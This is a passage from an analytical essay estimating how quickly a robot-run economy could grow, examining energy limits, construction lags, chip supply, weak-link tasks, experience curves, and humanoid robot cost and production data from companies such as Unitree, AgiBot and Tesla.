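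Waste heat limits every energy source that adds to the heat the Earth absorbs from the sun. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 TW of the 173,000 TW of sunlight that reaches it. Nuclear plants that released 1% of the absorbed amount, or 1,200 TW, would warm the Earth by about 0.7°C, before feedbacks such as extra water vapour. That output is 67 times the world's present energy use, or about six doublings. Ten times that output would cause about 7°C of warming. Solar panels mostly use energy that would have warmed the ground anyway, although dark panels on pale desert absorb some extra heat.

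Solar power needs land. Binder's solar film would supply about 6,000 TW if it covered all the land on Earth. Covering a tenth of the land would supply about 600 TW, or 33 times present energy use. Davidson and Hadshar imagine using 5% of the sunlight that reaches the planet, or about 10,000 TW, which is enough for 100 trillion robots at 100 watts each. That is more than the film could supply from all the land, so it would require more efficient panels or the use of the oceans.

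Some materials would run short sooner. Making enough film for around 100 TW would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium, although seawater contains plenty of iodine and other designs might avoid caesium.

Faster growth reaches these limits sooner. If energy use grew in step with output, an economy growing at 0.45 per year would reach 33 times today's energy use in about eight years, and one that doubled every year would reach it in five. If Binder's power system grew from 18 TW and doubled every 16 days, it would cover a tenth of the land in less than three months and all of it in four and a half months.

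## Construction time, chips and tasks that still need people

The solar power system that could double every 16 days depends on robots building factories within weeks, whereas most factories today take one to two years to build. An economy can still grow exponentially when construction is slow, but the faster it could otherwise grow, the more slow construction reduces its growth rate.

### The cost of waiting

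Suppose an economy reinvests everything it makes, and materials become working capital τ years after the economy commits them. Without this construction lag it would grow at a rate *g*₀. With the lag, the capital that starts work today consists of materials made τ years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of *e*^(−*gτ*). The growth rate is therefore

*g* = *g*₀ × *e*^(−*gτ*)

Because *g* appears on both sides of the equation, a computer has to find it by trial and error. If *g*₀ is 0.8 and the lag is half a year, *g* is about 0.59. At that growth rate, the economy was 74% of its present size six months ago, and 0.8 × 0.74 is about 0.59.

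| Growth per year without a lag | Growth with a half-year lag | Doubling time without a lag | Doubling time with the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.59 | 10 months | 14 months |
| 8 | 2.4 | 1 month | 3.5 months |
| 80 | 5.4 | 3 days | 7 weeks |

Making the machines ten times as productive raises growth only fourfold, and another tenfold improvement slightly more than doubles it. An economy that doubled every month would have been 1/64 of its present size half a year ago. With a half-year lag, that smaller economy would have had to make all the capital now coming into service, which would require a *g*₀ above 500.

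Ordinary cost figures leave out most of the effect of construction time. As *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains, the recorded cost of a plant already includes interest on the money tied up during construction. At 5% interest, a two-year wait adds about 10% to the cost, but in an economy growing at 0.8 per year, the same materials could have multiplied almost fivefold in that time.

Binder recalculates the growth rate of the whole American economy with separate lags for equipment and structures. The table shows annual growth at emergency utilisation, including robots and computing.

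| Equipment lag | No structure lag | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 years | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

When both lags are six months, growth is 0.58, almost exactly what the one-sector formula gives. Even in the slowest case in the table, the economy doubles in a year and a half. The lags are average waits, so a two-year lag corresponds to about four years of construction.

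In Part 3, Binder gives each industry its own lag. He also counts transport, time in production, and commissioning, the work of getting a finished plant to run properly. Steel spends about three days in production, aluminium and cement a week, and an advanced chip 90 days. Even at the record building speeds he assumes, concrete has to harden and furnace linings have to cure. The resulting growth rate of 0.68 is close to the simpler table's 0.66 for lags of 0.1 years and six months, so the extra detail changes little at these speeds. It would matter more for the faster economies in Part 3, because each month of delay reduces their growth by a larger share.

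### Build times and order backlogs

Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and Binder treats about six months as the best current practice for building a large industrial plant. He thinks robots working around the clock could cut this to between three and six months.

Data centres show a similar gap between the record and the norm. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, the Colossus supercomputer took 122 days to build, but one to two years is more typical. Very large sites take one to three years, and Meta's planned Hyperion cluster, which will draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years. Epoch AI is concerned that lead times lengthen as projects get bigger. A machine economy could avoid part of this problem by building many plants of ordinary size. But its builders would all need cranes, steel and transformers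 at once, so one project's record is weak evidence of what an entire economy could do.

Buyers often wait much longer for specialised equipment than it takes to make. A large power transformer takes about three months to manufacture. *Counting Atoms* (2026), an unsigned website, puts the wait for one at 128 to 144 weeks in March 2026, so roughly nine-tenths of that wait is queueing. It also reports gas-turbine backlogs extending to 2029. Binder counts only the three months of manufacturing.

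That choice is right for balanced growth, in which transformer factories expand as fast as demand for transformers. It is too optimistic for the first few years, when the missing factories still have to be built. The transition model in *The AI Industrial Explosion* covers those years, but it has only 71 sectors, so it treats capacity for making lathes as if it could also make turbines.

Data-centre companies could afford to help gas-turbine makers expand faster. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on the supply of power for data centres, considers 100 gigawatts of gas generation costing $100 billion. If the companies paid twice as much to get it sooner, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of the turbine makers' capital spending. Generation is about 7% of the cost of a data centre, so the companies might find the higher price worthwhile. The turbine makers would still need time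 to build and equip new plants.

### Would advanced chips hold everything up?

Robots can't work without AI to control them, and that AI needs chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes the feedback loop that an automated economy would need, in which robots build and run chip factories and the chips support more and better AI. One reader of Binder's Part 1 suspected that this loop would be the slowest part of the economy, because doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year might be difficult with current technology.

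Binder, under the username djbinder, replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about cost. If chip plants take longer to build, the economy can start more of them in advance.

A rough calculation supports him on cost. Suppose an economy would otherwise double every year, but the capital for making chips takes an average of three years to start producing anything. The industry then has to prepare for demand eight times today's. If chip-making would have been 1% of all capital without the delay, the effect is about the same as raising that share to 7%, and growth falls by only about 6%.

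The reader replied that money might not be enough to expand such a complex industry quickly, and that the shortage might appear only after the fourth doubling. Binder acknowledged that he had not studied chips in detail and that a larger sector could hide a bottleneck. He also pointed out that Part 1 describes an economy already arranged for fast growth, which would have started building its chip plants years earlier. Today's economy has not done this, so a chip shortage is a bigger threat to the first few doublings than to balanced growth.

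The blog post *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* suggests that even human-level AI with humanoid robots might raise the growth rate of chip manufacturing by only 20–30% over two to three years. One reason is that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines used to print the finest circuits, takes 12 to 18 months to fill an order.

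A long lead time does not by itself prevent rapid growth. To double its deliveries every year with an 18-month lead time, ASML would have to start building 2.8 machines for every one it delivered. The difficulty is that its suppliers would have to grow just as fast, including any that are the only source of a part.

The post's argument about learning is stronger. A new chip plant raises its yield, the share of its chips that work, by sending silicon wafers through thousands of steps, finding the faults and adjusting the process. If each wafer takes 90 days, engineers who need finished wafers would get about four rounds of results a year, however well they analyzed them. Running more wafers at once would give them more data but no extra rounds. Part 3 assumes that AI would cut most production times to a third, which would allow about 12 rounds a year. Plants that copy a working one can start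 with its settings, so slow learning should delay new types of chip more than additional plants for existing types.

Recent growth in computing is encouraging, but the number of chip plants and lithography machines could have grown much more slowly. Korinek and McKelvey's estimate that American AI computing output doubled every seven months in 2024 and 2025 includes gains from better chips. Manufacturers can also make more AI chips by switching plants from other products, until there are few left to switch. *Counting Atoms* identifies electrical equipment, not chips, as the main cause of delay for new data centres in early 2026, although a shortage of one input can easily hide a shortage of another.

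If the most advanced chips ran short, an economy could make more of the older kinds, which don't need EUV machines but take more hardware and electricity for the same computation. Binder's pessimistic case gives an idea of how much this might slow growth. With robots and computing ten times as expensive, the economy would still double in a year and a half.

### Weak links

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones) sets out a general model of how one scarce input can hold back all the others.

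Production in this model consists of many tasks, and plenty of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another:

*Y* = (average of *X*ᵢ^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* below zero

Here *Y* is output and *X*ᵢ is the amount of task *i* done. Suppose there are 20 equally important tasks, the economy does one unit of each, and *ρ* is −1, so output is 1. If machines do unlimited amounts of 19 tasks, those terms fall to zero, the average falls to 1/20, and output rises to 20. Output can't rise further until somebody does more of the last task, the weak link.

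Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe the same relationship with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − *ρ*). A σ of zero means that production needs every task in fixed proportions. With their value of 0.3, unlimited automation of tasks that now account for a third of GDP would raise output by less than a fifth.

Jones and Tonetti's model also implies that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, American private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, because better machines for the tasks already automated would not have raised productivity in the others. The figure falls to 57% if σ is 0.1. It also relies on ChatGPT's estimates of how many tasks firms automated each year, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement".

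If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in their model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, once machines take over the last tasks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives a simpler illustration. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive.

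These forecasts are consistent with Binder's growth rates. In Jones and Tonetti's model, output is also proportional to capital once machines can do every task, and growth is explosive. Binder assumes that machines can already do every task, while Jones and Tonetti ask how long it takes to reach that point. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the wider disagreement about AI and growth to weak links.

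Aghion and colleagues add that an automated task can still hold back growth if nobody can improve how it is done. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but the laws of thermodynamics leave power plants little room for improvement. This is a good argument against ever-accelerating growth but a weaker one against steady doubling, because an economy that can't improve its power plants can still build twice as many.

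### If one task in twenty needs people

Binder replies that a few tasks machines can't do would matter less than they seem to, because workers freed from the other tasks could do them. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. He expects that somebody would probably have automated the remaining tasks by then.

The weak-link formula can test this. In this example, people start out doing 20 equally important tasks, and machines then take over 19 of them and do unlimited amounts of each. The table shows the resulting output, relative to a starting level of 1.

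| Elasticity σ | Freed workers can't do the last task | All freed workers can do it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 |

Binder's twentyfold growth is the most conservative figure in the right-hand column. But with fixed proportions and no retraining, output doesn't grow at all. If one in five freed workers could learn the last task, the number of people doing it would rise 4.8-fold, and so could output under fixed proportions.

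Retraining would be easiest if the remaining work were already a small part of many people's jobs. For example, a technician who now spends two hours a week diagnosing faults could do it all week. Retraining would be much harder if only a few specialists with years of experience did the work. Davidson and Hadshar expect an early stage in which AI directs human labour, which could help people do physical work they had never trained for, though AI might be least able to teach the tasks it can't do itself.

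Even if everyone can retrain, human labor would still limit growth once output has grown twentyfold. Twentyfold growth is 4.3 doublings, which takes a little over four years in an economy that doubles every year. To keep doubling every year after that under fixed proportions, the economy would have to halve the human work needed per unit of output each year, from 5% of the original amount to 2.5% and then 1.25%.

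### Unwritten know-how and unattended factories

Some of the last tasks may be hard to automate because nobody has written down how to do them. An experienced operator may know from a machine's sound that a bearing is failing but be unable to explain how they can tell. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. Workers usually acquire it on the job. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) is about how it passes from one generation to the next. If machines took over beginners' work first, fewer people would learn to handle the problems that machines still couldn't solve.

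AI has a large advantage here because robots with the same software can share what any of them learns. Feynman also counted on this. The first chip plant or steel mill might need years of expert help, but the hundredth might need very little if the plants are similar enough.

The engineer who replied to Feynman described robotic machining cells where workers still spent between half an hour and two hours per shift correcting the parts' dimensions after tool changes. That is 6–25% of the time a machinist would spend staying at the machine for an eight-hour shift. The same workers could run between four and 16 times as many machines, fewer than the 20 in Binder's example. This is one engineer's account of one company, and it leaves out major breakdowns.

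People can do some of this work remotely. Binder notes that operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and that surgeons have operated by remote control. These examples show that machines have the strength and precision for skilled work when a person controls them. Remote control saves travel and idle time, so one expert could help many factories, but difficult repairs would still take up the expert's attention.

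Commissioning combines many of these problems, because a new plant has faults that nobody has seen before. Part 3 includes commissioning delays for 19 industries, such as metals, chemicals, chips and electric power, and assumes that AI would cut them to about a third. A month of commissioning slows growth more than a month of construction, because all the plant's capital is already in place but not yet producing. In the one-sector economy with a *g*₀ of 0.8 and a half-year lag, six months of commissioning would lower growth from 0.59 to 0.49 per year and lengthen the doubling time from 14 months to 17. Cutting commissioning to two months would reduce the doubling time to 15 months.

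## How robot costs fall as output grows

Most of the growth rates so far are based on the assumption that a machine takes as much equipment and material to build after ten doublings as before. In practice, products usually get cheaper as manufacturers build more of them. If this held for everything a machine economy makes, each doubling would take less time than the one before.

### Wright's curve

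In 1936, the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright published a study of what airplanes cost to build. Each time the total number built doubled, the labour cost per airplane fell by about 20%. Economists call this relationship an experience curve, or Wright's law:

cost = *c*₁ × *Z*^(−*b*)

Here *Z* is the number of units built so far, *c*₁ is the cost of the first one and *b* is the experience exponent. The learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time *Z* doubles, is 1 − 2^(−*b*). Unit cost halves after 1/*b* doublings. At a learning rate of 20%, *b* is 0.32 and unit cost halves every 3.1 doublings.

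According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, Wright stated his rule for the average labour cost of all the airplanes built so far. The newest airplane costs less than that average (about 68% of it once a factory has built many), but both fall at the same rate. As Thompson (2012) notes in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, Wright did not call his result a learning curve and offered three different explanations for it.

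In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd applies the rule to humanoid robots, starting from a cost of $100,000 and a learning rate of 20%. Ten doublings of production, or roughly a thousandfold increase, multiply the cost by 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107, reducing it to about $11,000, close to the cost of making a car. A $10,000 robot working around the clock for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour, or roughly twice that with maintenance.

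The result depends heavily on the learning rate. Todd reports estimates of 5% to 40% for other industries. After ten doublings, the same robot would cost $60,000 at 5% and $600 at 40%.

### How well the rule predicts costs

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested Wright's law on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted the curve to the data up to some past year, forecast later costs and compared the forecasts with actual costs. Wright's law did best of the rules they tried. A generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year regardless of output, did almost as well. The two are hard to tell apart because output of most of the technologies grew exponentially, so it doubled at regular intervals.

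Learning rates vary widely between products. The exponents below come from *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), which covers 51 technologies.

| Technology | Exponent *b* | Learning rate | Doublings to halve cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.85 | 44% | 1.2 |
| Solar panels | 0.38 | 23% | 2.6 |
| Primary aluminium | 0.21 | 13% | 4.9 |
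| Primary magnesium | 0.13 | 9% | 7.6 |
| Wind turbines | 0.07 | 5% | 14 |

These technologies probably improved faster than a typical product. The data come mostly from experience curves that other researchers had published, and Lafond and colleagues kept only technologies with a significant rate of improvement.

Davidson and Hadshar could not find trustworthy data on how robot costs fall as output grows. The one estimate they list, from the investment firm ARK Invest, is that costs halve with every doubling of output, which would be a faster decline than for transistors. ARK does not provide the raw data.

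### What humanoid robots cost

The Chinese company Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025 and has published enough figures to work out its costs. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* and China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) give the number sold. 张's *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至* (2026) gives the revenue, and 郑's *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* (2026) gives the gross margin, the share of the price left after paying to make the robot.

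| Year | Humanoids sold | Average price (yuan) | Gross margin | Cost per robot (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 593,000 | 88% | 73,000 |
| 2024 | 410 | 261,000 | 69% | 80,000 |
| 2025 | 5,217 | 166,000 | 63% | 61,000 |

Unitree's average robot price fell by 72% in two years, mostly because its profit margin shrank. The cost of making a robot fell by only about a sixth, to roughly $8,900. The 2023 cost figure covers only five robots, too few to say much about costs that year. From 2024 to 2025, cumulative sales doubled almost four times and cost fell by 24%, a learning rate of about 7% per doubling. Some of that fall may reflect a shift to the G1, introduced in 2024, which is smaller and cheaper to make than the earlier H1.

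Unitree's four-legged robots have a longer record. They sold for an average of 38,600 yuan in 2022 and, according to KrASIA's *What is the secret behind Unitree’s high gross margins?*, 27,200 yuan in the first nine months of 2025. If the margin in 2022 was the same as in 2023, the cost per robot fell by about 46% while total sales since the start of 2022 doubled nearly four times. That implies a learning rate of roughly 15%. Counting robots sold before 2022 would mean fewer doublings and so a higher rate.

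Unitree's cheapest humanoid, the R1 Air, starts at 29,900 yuan ($4,300), according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai*. This is already well below Todd's price after ten doublings, but the R1 Air can't do a factory worker's job. Nobody yet sells a robot that can do every production task, so there is no price history for one.

More capable robots need more expensive parts. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts the cost of a humanoid's parts at $30,000 to $150,000 and reports a common long-term target of under $20,000. Actuators, the motors and gears that move the joints, account for 40–60% of the parts cost. Sensors account for 10–20%, computing for 10–15%, and the frame and the battery for 5–10% each.

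McKinsey expects shortages of compact gearboxes, roller screws and force sensors, which few suppliers make and which require very precise machining or calibration. A reader of Todd's essay similarly objected to comparing robots with cars. The reader argued that cars tolerate loose fits and that surgical robots, which cost about $3 million, are a better comparison. Unitree's costs show that a walking robot can be far cheaper than that, but they are little evidence of what hands that can assemble a gearbox would cost.

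Car makers already use motors, batteries and ordinary bearings in huge numbers, so these parts are easier to obtain, but building more robots would add little to the experience of making them. Suppose the cost of a $100,000 robot is split evenly between specialised parts and parts it shares with cars. If robot production grows a thousandfold, production of the specialised parts doubles about ten times, which cuts their cost to about $5,400 at a 20% learning rate. If production of the shared parts doubles only once, they still cost $40,000. The robot then costs about $45,000, compared with about $11,000 if production of all its parts had doubled ten times.

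### Does higher output lower costs?

An experience curve shows that cost and output are related, but lower costs may cause higher output rather than the reverse. Cheaper products attract more buyers, and costs can fall for reasons unrelated to how many units a factory has made, such as better materials from another industry.

Suppose nobody learns anything from production, and outside progress lowers cost by 5% a year. Demand grows by 10% a year on its own, and by another 1% for each 1% fall in price. Output then grows by 15% a year and doubles every 4.6 years, and cost falls by 21% with each doubling. A learning curve fitted to these data would give a learning rate of 21%, although the true rate is zero.

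In the extreme case of milk, output grew by less than 1% a year over 78 years in Lafond and colleagues' data, while dairy farming steadily improved. Because Wright's law ties all of that improvement to less than one doubling of output, it gives a learning rate of 83%.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) separated the two effects in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, using data on American weapons production in the Second World War. Battlefield needs, rather than prices, largely determined how much the armed forces ordered. From March 1942, the official criteria for placing contracts put speed of delivery first and no longer included price.

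Production also rose and then fell, rather than rising steadily over time. Ford's output of one model of armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply the following spring, but labour hours per car kept falling. The researchers could therefore estimate how much of the fall in cost came from experience and how much from a time trend, meaning progress that would have happened regardless of output.

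| Data | Learning rate if all progress comes from experience | Learning rate after allowing for a time trend | Share of cost decline due to time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices in seven branches of the War Department | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer conclude that experience and the time trend contributed about equally to falling costs. This is good evidence that raising output lowers costs, but the result for contract prices is fragile because the effect of experience disappears when the model allows each branch its own time trend.

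The lower rates, for costs and prices, are more relevant to a machine economy. Wartime factories could reduce labour hours by installing more machinery, but an automated economy grows faster only if it needs less machinery for each unit of output.

Output would double faster in a machine economy, leaving less time between doublings for the time trend to lower costs. Suppose a product's output has been doubling every three and a half years, and its cost has fallen 20% with each doubling, half of that due to the time trend. If output doubled every year instead, cost would fall by only about 13% per doubling. AI could offset this by speeding up research elsewhere in the economy.

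### Learning in a self-replicating economy

If the cost of machines halves, the same output pays for twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. With learning, the growth rate therefore rises with the stock of machines, *K*:

*g* = *g*₀ × (*K*/*K*₀)^*b*

Suppose that cost halves every three doublings, so *b* is 1/3, and that the economy starts at 0.693 per year, a pace at which doubling takes a year. The first three doublings take 2.16 years. The next three take half as long, and the three after that half as long again. Infinitely many doublings fit into 4.3 years, because the limit is

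1/(*b* × *g*₀) = 1/(0.333 × 0.693) = 4.3 years

No real economy can become infinite, so the table shows the time needed for a 32-fold expansion, or five doublings.

| Doublings to halve cost | Learning rate | Years until growth is infinite on paper | Years to grow 32-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 21% | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 13% | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 7% | 14.4 | 4.2 |
| No learning | 0% | Never | 5.0 |

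Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. They base this on evidence from other products and on an estimate of three doublings for the economy as a whole. The wartime figures for costs and prices, after allowing for the time trend, imply 9 to 18 doublings. If so, learning would shorten the first 32-fold expansion by less than a year.

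The calculation assumes that all capital goods get cheaper at the same rate. In Binder's tables, even free robots and computing would raise growth only slightly. Lasting acceleration requires cheaper power plants, steel mills and machine tools. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that a capital good whose cost falls more slowly as output grows could hold back the rest.

Manufacturers also have much more experience making older products. If the world has already made four times as many machine tools as it now uses, building enough to double the number in use would raise cumulative production by only a quarter, or about a third of a doubling. Costs would therefore fall more slowly at first than the formula implies.

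Construction lags rule out infinite growth. Growth could still accelerate, but by much less than costs fall. Materials and energy also set a minimum cost that experience cannot remove.

Davidson and Hadshar extend the curve to 100 trillion robots, a billion times as many as people have built so far. At that scale, the doubling time is a few days in their conservative case and a few hours in their middle case. It is less than a second in their most aggressive case, which mainly shows how unreliable the curve becomes this far outside the data. Davidson and Hadshar instead put the shortest doubling time at days or weeks, based on how fast fruit flies and rats multiply.

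More capable AI might learn more from each unit built, but it is disputed whether this would make the curve permanently steeper. Learning ten times as much from every robot could have the same effect as building ten times as many. With *b* at 1/3, this would cut costs once by 54%, and they would then fall at the old rate.

Those who expect a steeper curve point out that modern engineers can design a working rope bridge on the first attempt, while earlier builders failed many times first. A sceptic can reply that a permanently steeper curve would require AI's advantage over human engineers per unit to keep growing, from tenfold to more than a thousandfold. That could happen if human engineers ran out of improvements to make and AI did not.

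The two views have similar consequences in the simple model. A one-off tenfold gain in experience brings the point of infinite growth forward from 4.3 years to 2.0, and doubling the exponent brings it to 2.2. The difference is larger for a 32-fold expansion, which takes 1.4 years with the one-off gain and 1.9 with the steeper curve. The steeper curve is slower here because it needs several doublings to take effect.

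## How fast robot production is growing

Experience can lower the cost of robots only if manufacturers keep doubling the number they have built. Output of humanoid robots has been doubling about every six months, but manufacturers still ship only tens of thousands a year, mostly for research, teaching and shows. The number of mechanical arms, the robots that do most of the work in factories today, doubles only about every eight years.

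### Industrial arms and mobile robots

An industrial robot is typically a programmable arm that welds, lifts or assembles things from a fixed position. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, publishes yearly statistics on them. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that 5 million were in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots that year, 11% more than in 2024. China installed 354,000, or 59%, of them. Its installations grew by 20%, while Japan's fell by 19% and Germany's by 8%.

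The stock of robots grew 9%, or by about 410,000, so nearly 200,000 of the new robots replaced retired ones. IFR expects installations to reach 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which is growth of about 7% a year after 2026. Its forecasts can be too low; a year earlier, it had expected only 575,000 installations in 2025.

Sales of mobile robots are growing faster than sales of robot arms. According to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), manufacturers sold 117,500 robots for transport and logistics in 2025, up 21%. Consumers bought 34.2 million robots, mostly for household chores, up 37%. These growth rates are less reliable than those for arms because they come from a sample of 238 suppliers that changes from year to year.

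### How many humanoids makers ship

Estimates of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares counts by the research firms Smart Analytics Global and Counterpoint with one by a Chinese industry alliance. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives a figure from another research firm, IDC. The highest count comes from Zhang Feng, the head of a Chinese industry body, cited in 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

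| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January–June 2026 | Increase on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 272% |
| Counterpoint | Over 22,000 | Nearly 300% |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | 432% |
| Chinese industry alliance (Chinese makers only) | Over 30,000 | – |
| Zhang Feng (China only) | Over 40,000 | – |

The three growth figures imply that shipments doubled every five to six months. Sources may disagree about the numbers partly because they define "humanoid" differently. Unitree, for example, excludes two-armed wheeled robots from its total.

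AgiBot, a Chinese company, was the largest maker in that half-year, shipping over 8,600 humanoids by IDC's count. China Money Network's *China’s Dominance in Humanoid Robot Shipments Propels Global Scale-Up* (2026) reports that AgiBot built its 15,000th robot less than three months after its 10,000th. That is a pace of more than 20,000 a year, though the total may include robots that aren't humanoids.

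Production, shipments and sales can also differ within one company. In 2025 Unitree made 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and recorded 5,215 as sold, because some customers had not yet formally accepted theirs. *宇树的610亿发行市值，多少属于机器人，多少属于人形故事* (陈, 2026) reports these figures from the company's prospectus, which also cites estimates of about 150 humanoids each for the American companies Figure and Agility Robotics. Neither company has confirmed its estimate. Investors nevertheless valued Figure at $39 billion in September 2025.

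Announced capacity is a poor guide to output. Agility aims to make 10,000 robots a year at its RoboFab factory but currently makes between 150 and 500. It has orders for only about 1,000 robots, to be delivered over several years.

Few of the humanoids work in factories. Research and education brought in 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue and industrial uses only about 9%, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*. IFR counts about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold in 2025 for commercial and professional work, but says that most current applications are specialised and often need a person to control the robot remotely. Selling humanoids is also not yet reliably profitable. UBTech, another large Chinese maker, lost 715 million yuan in 2025, excluding one-off items, on revenue of 2 billion yuan from all its products.

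### Why the first year of a ramp seldom predicts the fifth

Manufacturers call the increase from the first few units to full production a ramp. It usually starts on a pilot line, where technicians build robots largely by hand and engineers change the design whenever something fails. To make more, the company needs tooling (the moulds, dies and fixtures that shape and hold each part). Tooling makes parts cheap and uniform, but it takes months to produce and often fits only one design. A company may have to scrap tooling it orders before the design is settled, but it can't raise output until the tooling arrives.

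The company also has to improve its yield, the share of robots that work without repairs. If assembly has 20 steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the yield is only 36%. Raising each step's success rate to 99% increases the yield to 82%, so the same line more than doubles its output of good robots. It can't double its output this way again, because yield can't exceed 100%.

Suppliers also run out of spare capacity. A supplier that already makes a million gearboxes can sell a robot maker a thousand, but it would have to build another plant before it could fill an order for a million. Early growth is therefore a poor guide to later growth, which depends on how fast the whole supply chain can expand.

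Unitree shows how quickly growth rates can change. Its humanoid shipments rose sixtyfold in 2024, from nine robots the year before, and tenfold in 2025. Three more years of tenfold growth would bring shipments to 5.5 million in 2028. But Unitree's total revenue grew by only 56% in the first nine months of 2026 (Chen, 2026), down from 335% in 2025 (Robotics and Automation News, 2026).

Revenue includes sales of four-legged robots, and it understates growth in the number of robots because prices have fallen. Still, Unitree acknowledged slower growth in the first half of the year. According to 香港中通社's *宇樹科技發布科創板上市公告書* (2026), the company attributed this to a larger base to grow from, cooling enthusiasm for the industry and tougher competition. Given AgiBot's rise, the industry as a whole may not have slowed.

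Tesla has fallen far short of its production targets for its humanoid robot, Optimus. In March 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told employees that the company hoped to make about 5,000 that year. The research firm Omdia puts shipments at 150, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Unitree ships more than 5,500 humanoid robots in 2025*. In August 2026 Tesla was still using Optimus mainly for its own development and testing, and had not put it on sale. Tesla already made cars by the million, so experience of mass production was evidently not enough to meet the targets.

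### Epoch AI's estimates

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from Epoch AI, is the most detailed study of the question. It begins with the growth of five types of robot between 2022 and 2025.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
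| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The reported average doubling time is about three years. This matches a simple average of the doubling times for the five robot types. The slow growth of robot arms raises that average. Averaging the growth rates instead would give a doubling time of about 15 months. The figures for each type are more useful than either average.

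If the trends continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids by 2031. Denain and Rivière call this highly speculative, because production started from almost nothing and most buyers don't yet use humanoids for productive work. They put more trust in the trend for four-legged robots, which companies buy for inspection and security.

**Sudden demand.** The study next covers what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work and demand for them jumped. It compares this with six cases in which war suddenly raised demand for a product. The figures show how many times larger production became each year, before and after demand rose.

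| Case | Before | After | After divided by before |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

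Denain and Rivière take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases, leaving out the fastest and the slowest. Production of four-legged robots now grows 2.3-fold a year. A boost in that range would raise growth to between 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold a year, and they estimate the resulting doubling time at five to eight months. For arms, drones and wheeled robots, the doubling time would be 10 to 16 months.

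Robot production could grow faster or slower than this comparison suggests. A robot that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more than a new tank, so companies would spend more to remove bottlenecks. But wartime governments could order car factories to make weapons, and few governments would do that for robots.

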